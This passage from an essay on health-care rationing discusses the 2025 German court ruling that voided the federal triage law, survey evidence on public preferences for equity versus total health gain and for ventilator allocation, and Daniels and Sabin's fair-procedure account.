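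The ban on reallocation limited even this aim. If Ana reached the hospital an hour before Ben, she would keep the ventilator even if his chance of survival was much better. Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, complained to the court that the law interfered with their professional freedom.

The court agreed in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. It held that freedom of occupation covers a doctor's choice of treatment, and that only a legislature with power over the matter may restrict that freedom. The federal parliament lacked that power because the law dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than fighting one. The court therefore declared the whole provision void from the beginning, with two of the eight judges dissenting.

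Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) welcomed the result on behalf of that state's doctors. However, the court did not decide whether the survival rule or the ban on reallocation was fair, so its decision supports neither side of the moral dispute. The 2021 order remains in force, so Germany still has a duty to protect disabled patients but no longer has the law meant to protect them.

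That task now seems to fall to the 16 states. The Senat von Berlin's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), a written answer from Berlin's state government, says that all of them should adopt the same rules. Otherwise a patient's protection could depend on which state they were in.

The content of those rules is still in dispute. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat demanded that the states keep the ban on reallocation. It also went further than the old law and argued that when several patients each have a real chance of surviving, doctors should not compare their chances at all. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then have equal standing, and the hospital would have to choose by lottery or order of arrival. An equal lottery would save 0.73 lives on average instead of 0.9. The Rochester figures suggest a smaller loss across a whole population of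 patients, since the best rule that ignores age, the full SOFA score, saved only 17 more lives per thousand than a lottery.

*Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026) reports interviews with 14 military and 12 civilian doctors in Germany. The doctors generally thought that triage should save as many people as possible, and that taking treatment from one patient to give it to another with much better prospects is unavoidable in a pandemic. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but it suggests that many doctors who would have to apply a renewed ban on such reallocation might regard it as a mistake.

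In June 2026 the joint conference of Germany's state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that the country needs a law that both prevents discrimination and gives doctors legal certainty. The ministers asked for a draft text and a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law themselves or whether it has to be a federal one after all (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, 2026).

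## What the public chooses

Ministers, judges and medical societies wrote or struck down the pandemic's triage rules, and the people who might have needed a ventilator had little say. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have been asking the public how they would share out scarce care. Most respondents would give up some total health for a fairer distribution, but the amount varies greatly with the question asked.

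### A worse test for everyone

Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked people to choose a screening test for a population at low risk of colon cancer. With a fixed budget, the government could offer a cheap test to everyone and prevent 1,000 deaths, or offer a better test to half the population and prevent 1,100. Fifty-six per cent of prospective jurors chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making. Most who chose it cited equity. Fewer said that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it.

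In *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, Li, Wong and colleagues put the same question to 881 medical students and doctors in the Boston area. Thirty-six per cent of students, 44 per cent of doctors in training and 53 per cent of practising doctors chose the cheap test for everyone. In an earlier Swiss survey that they cite, only 26 per cent of doctors chose the better test.

It is hard to say what kind of equality these people were defending. Suppose there are a million people and a lottery decides which half gets the better test. Giving everyone the cheap test lowers each person's risk of dying of colon cancer by 0.1 percentage points. The lottery lowers it by an expected 0.11 points, since each person has an even chance of a 0.22-point reduction. Everyone therefore has a better prospect under the lottery, and 100 more people survive. Giving everyone the cheap test equalises only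 access to a test, and it doesn't favour anyone who is worse off.

However, the scenario does not mention a lottery, and some of Li's respondents worried about how anyone could select half the population fairly, which is a sensible worry about real governments.

Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, found that people favoured the more widely available test more strongly when it covered the whole population than when it covered only half. An egalitarian can reply that covering everyone is special because it alone leaves nobody out, but who counts as "everyone" depends on the population specified in the questionnaire. For example, a test that reaches all the patients in one state reaches only some of the patients in the country.

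### Trading people instead of years

Most quality weights come from the time trade-off, in which people answer questions about their own lives. In the person trade-off, they choose between groups of other people. For example, one question might be how many people a programme would have to cure of moderate leg pain to be as good as one that cures 100 people of severe breathlessness. Someone who answers 500 values curing one breathless patient as much as curing five with leg pain.

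Researchers can compare the answer with the one that QALYs imply. Suppose a year with leg pain has a quality weight of 0.9 and a year with breathlessness 0.5. Curing breathlessness gains five times as much health as curing leg pain, so a health maximiser would answer 500. Someone who answers 2,000 is giving the breathless patients' benefits four times the usual weight, perhaps because they are more severely ill. The method thus avoids the step that Rawls criticised, of moving from choices within one life to choices between people.

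Donald Patrick, James Bush and Milton Chen introduced the method in 1973, and the Norwegian health economist Erik Nord renamed and promoted it in the 1990s. According to the review *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, Nord's work and Ubel's were the first in a line of studies showing that people will accept a smaller total health gain to help the severely ill. The review cites an analysis of 19 studies, most of which found this preference, though its size depended heavily on how the experiment was designed.

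People's choices are sometimes consistent with maximising health benefits. In *Trading people versus trading time*, nearly all participants gave reasons consistent with maximising QALYs when neither condition threatened life, and their person trade-offs were close to those predicted by their time trade-offs. Yet many thought that everyone with severe breathlessness should be cured before anyone with leg pain. Taken literally, this means that curing leg pain in any number of people could not outweigh curing one person's severe breathlessness, which resembles Voorhoeve's view that some claims are too weak to count against others.

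In *How stable are people's preferences for giving priority to severely ill patients?*, Ubel (1999) asked 479 prospective jurors in Philadelphia to divide resources between severely ill patients who would improve a little and moderately ill patients who would improve considerably. Small changes in wording significantly reduced the priority they gave to the severely ill. When an even split was an option, most people chose it. An even split fits Broome's idea that everyone with a claim should get something, but it gives little guidance on who should get a ventilator or how large NICE's severity weights should be.

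### How much health people would give up for equality

Economists often measure concern about unequal health with a benefit trade-off. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) described one group that could expect 74 years in full health and another that could expect 62. In the first question, Programme A would give the healthier group seven more years and the less healthy group three. Programme B would give the healthier group three more years and the less healthy group eight. Each later question reduced the less healthy group's gain under B by one year, until the gain was only two years.

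The median respondent switched to A when B's benefit to the less healthy group fell from five years to four. At the midpoint, 4.5, B gives the two groups 7.5 years in total and A gives them ten, so this person would give up a quarter of the total gain. That corresponds to an ε of 5.36 in the formula used earlier to weight health gains by social group, and a year for the less healthy group counts 2.6 times as much as a year for the healthier one. With this ε, the programme for poorer areas in the earlier example scores 180 and the programme for everyone scores 151, even though the programme for poorer areas gains ten fewer QALYs.

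*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) and *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) used similar questions.

| | England | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 244 | 440 | 472 |
| Would give up total health for equality | 81.5% | 65.9% | About 89% |
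| Would hold back the healthier group even if the other gained nothing | 27.0% | 40.9% | 13.8% |
| Median weight on a year for the less healthy group | 6.9 | 7.2 | 2.6 |

The third row describes people who level down in Parfit's sense. Some chose B even in the last question, where both groups gained less than under A. Philosophers usually treat this choice as an absurdity that egalitarians must explain away, so its appearance in two-fifths of the American answers is surprising.

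Many of these people's answers may not reflect their real views. In the American survey, 154 respondents chose B all seven times and 132 chose A all seven times, so 65 per cent gave the same answer throughout. Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done so to finish quickly. The Dutch researchers tested whether people understood the task. Among those who did worst on the test, 19.8 per cent of the classifiable sets of answers were B every time and 18.3 per cent were A every time. Among those who did best, the figures were 4.9 and 1.1 per cent.

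Excluding confused respondents makes the surveys less representative of the public. The American study could use fewer than half of its 965 responses, and the Dutch study 472 of 1,101. The people left out of the Dutch analysis tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Weighting the remaining answers by age, sex and education corrects for this only if the excluded people would have answered like similar people who stayed in.

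Respondents to the Dutch survey also answered the questions twice, first about anonymous groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median answer was the same both times. About half of respondents gave income no weight of its own, 31 per cent gave extra priority to the poor, and 18 per cent to the rich. Most respondents were therefore concerned mainly with poor health rather than poverty.

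Other details of the scenario matter more. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?*, held discussion groups with 52 people. When they replaced an abstract programme with reminder letters for bowel cancer screening, the share of extreme egalitarian answers fell by 19 percentage points. They suggest that people hold patients partly responsible for ignoring a letter. *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health* similarly found less levelling down among 495 British and American respondents when the question concerned real rationing during COVID-19. Even so, the median weight in Ali's study never fell below 2.57.

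In a Norwegian survey, *Inequality Aversion in Health* (2025) gave the same people two sets of questions with different starting inequalities and found no convincing agreement between their answers. If a person has no stable ε, an economist cannot measure it in one setting and apply it in another. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* also shows that, at an ε of 10, the weight on the most deprived group in England ranges from 4.79 to 21.69 depending on how researchers measure health.

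Chechulina, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, found 115 studies of such trade-offs. Only ten tested for effects of framing or similar biases, and five of those found no significant effect. They also cite British estimates of how much weight to give a health gain for people with poor lifetime health, which range from 1 to 166.2. The surveys provide much stronger evidence for giving some priority to people with worse health than for any particular weight.

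Nearly all of these choices are hypothetical. Sullivan (2020), however, asked people to allocate a transplant among real cats with kidney failure. Eighty per cent responded to increases in total expected survival, while a small minority always chose the cat with the shortest life expectancy. People who respond to the total may still give the worse off some priority, but the result counts against the idea that most people care only about whoever is worst off.

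### Who should get the ventilator

*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) reports an August 2023 survey of 1,998 people in Europe and North America. Respondents were shown pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only ventilator. Without it, either patient would almost certainly die. A computer assigned the patients' characteristics at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic affected the choice.

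| Characteristic | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival instead of 20% | +18.6 |
| Aged 50 instead of 25 | −11.5 |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Disabled | −1 (not statistically significant) |
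| Already on the ventilator | No effect |

Ana, Ben and Cleo roughly match some of these categories. If the effects can simply be added together, Ana, with a 50 per cent chance of survival, scores 18.6. Cleo, a disabled 50-year-old with an 80 per cent chance, scores 17.4, and Ben, a 75-year-old with the same chance as Cleo, scores 1.6. A hospital trying to save the most lives would treat Ben, but on these scores the public would pass over him and divide almost evenly between Ana and Cleo.

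Respondents may favor younger patients because those patients have had less life or because they have more years to gain. When Adler and colleagues asked about patients who would gain the same number of years, only about half of respondents chose the younger one. This suggests that some of the preference for younger patients in triage surveys is a preference for saving more life-years.

Respondents then rated eight rules from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Treating those most likely to survive averaged 5.0, youngest first 4.4 and sickest first 4.2. First come, first served got 3.3, and a lottery came last with 2.4. Respondents rated both "most likely to survive" and "sickest first" as fair, although the two rules often select different patients.

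Although respondents rated lotteries poorly, 61.6 per cent left at least one choice to chance when given the option. They had this option in five of the ten pairs and used it in only 20.3 per cent of cases. The low rating is less decisive than it looks because the lottery rule would ignore every difference between patients, whereas the option let respondents use chance for particular pairs. Results for transplants are more favourable to equal chances. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* cites work by Ubel and George Loewenstein in which people preferred to give everyone a chance of an organ rather than exclude those least likely to benefit.

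The finding on patients already using the ventilator seems to conflict with the ban on reallocation that German lawmakers passed in 2022. But the respondents saw ventilator use only as a line in a profile, and may not have pictured switching off a machine.

### Should a health service follow the public?

*Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* argues that economists have no special authority to decide how much total health to give up for equality. This is a moral question, and in a publicly funded system the public pays for the care and bears the opportunity cost. The paper also illustrates how far public and professional opinion can differ. In a 1995 Australian survey, 81.4 per cent said it was unfair to discriminate against people with expensive illnesses unless the cost was extremely high, while 18.6 per cent would give priority to patients who cost less to treat. Asked why,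 people said that patients cannot be blamed for having a costly disease.

That is true, but patients who lose care when the money runs out are not to blame either, and the question did not mention them. Majorities can also be prejudiced. The preference for patients with children recalls the Seattle committee, and a health service should not adopt it merely because it is popular. Self-interest affects answers too. Dutch respondents classed as selfish gave the less healthy group more priority when they felt closer to it, but altruists showed no such link.

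Unstable answers are a reason not to copy survey numbers into a formula. They are a weaker reason to ignore the public, because philosophers also argue from reactions to imaginary cases, and nobody has shown that their reactions are unaffected by how the cases are worded. Surveys can show that few people want to maximise health regardless of who gets it, but not whether doing so would be wrong.

### Daniels and Sabin's fair procedure

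Norman Daniels thought that surveys of this kind ask useful questions but cannot replace moral deliberation. He argued that general principles of justice leave too much open, such as how much priority to give the worst off and when many small benefits outweigh a few large ones. With the psychiatrist James Sabin, he proposed in the late 1990s that where reasonable people disagree about such matters, they should look for a procedure that all of them can accept as fair. Their proposal, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

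1. The organisation that sets limits on care publishes its decisions and its reasons.
2. Those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the organisation revises it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Somebody enforces the first three conditions.

These conditions rule out bodies like the Seattle committee, which met in secret and gave no reasons. The British government fails the first condition when it refuses to publish its assessment of the drug-pricing deal. A patient who loses out under a published rule at least knows why and can argue that the rule is wrong.

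Critics object that the procedure leaves too many decisions open. Three hospitals could follow it perfectly and give the ventilator to Ana, Ben and Cleo respectively, because fair-minded people accept life-years, lives and youth as relevant reasons. The philosopher Annette Rid argued in 2009 that Daniels had not made clear how a fair process makes the resulting decision fair rather than merely legitimate. The outcome also depends heavily on who counts as fair-minded. Some members of the Seattle committee considered churchgoing relevant, though they probably thought they were fair-minded.

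Daniels and Sabin can answer that any procedure will sometimes produce a bad decision, and that theirs makes mistakes easier to find and correct. This is a good answer for patients who know a decision has harmed them, but a weaker one for those who lose care because the money went elsewhere, since they seldom know they have anything to appeal. A survey of randomly chosen people may represent these patients better than an appeals panel, if the questions tell respondents what other patients would lose.
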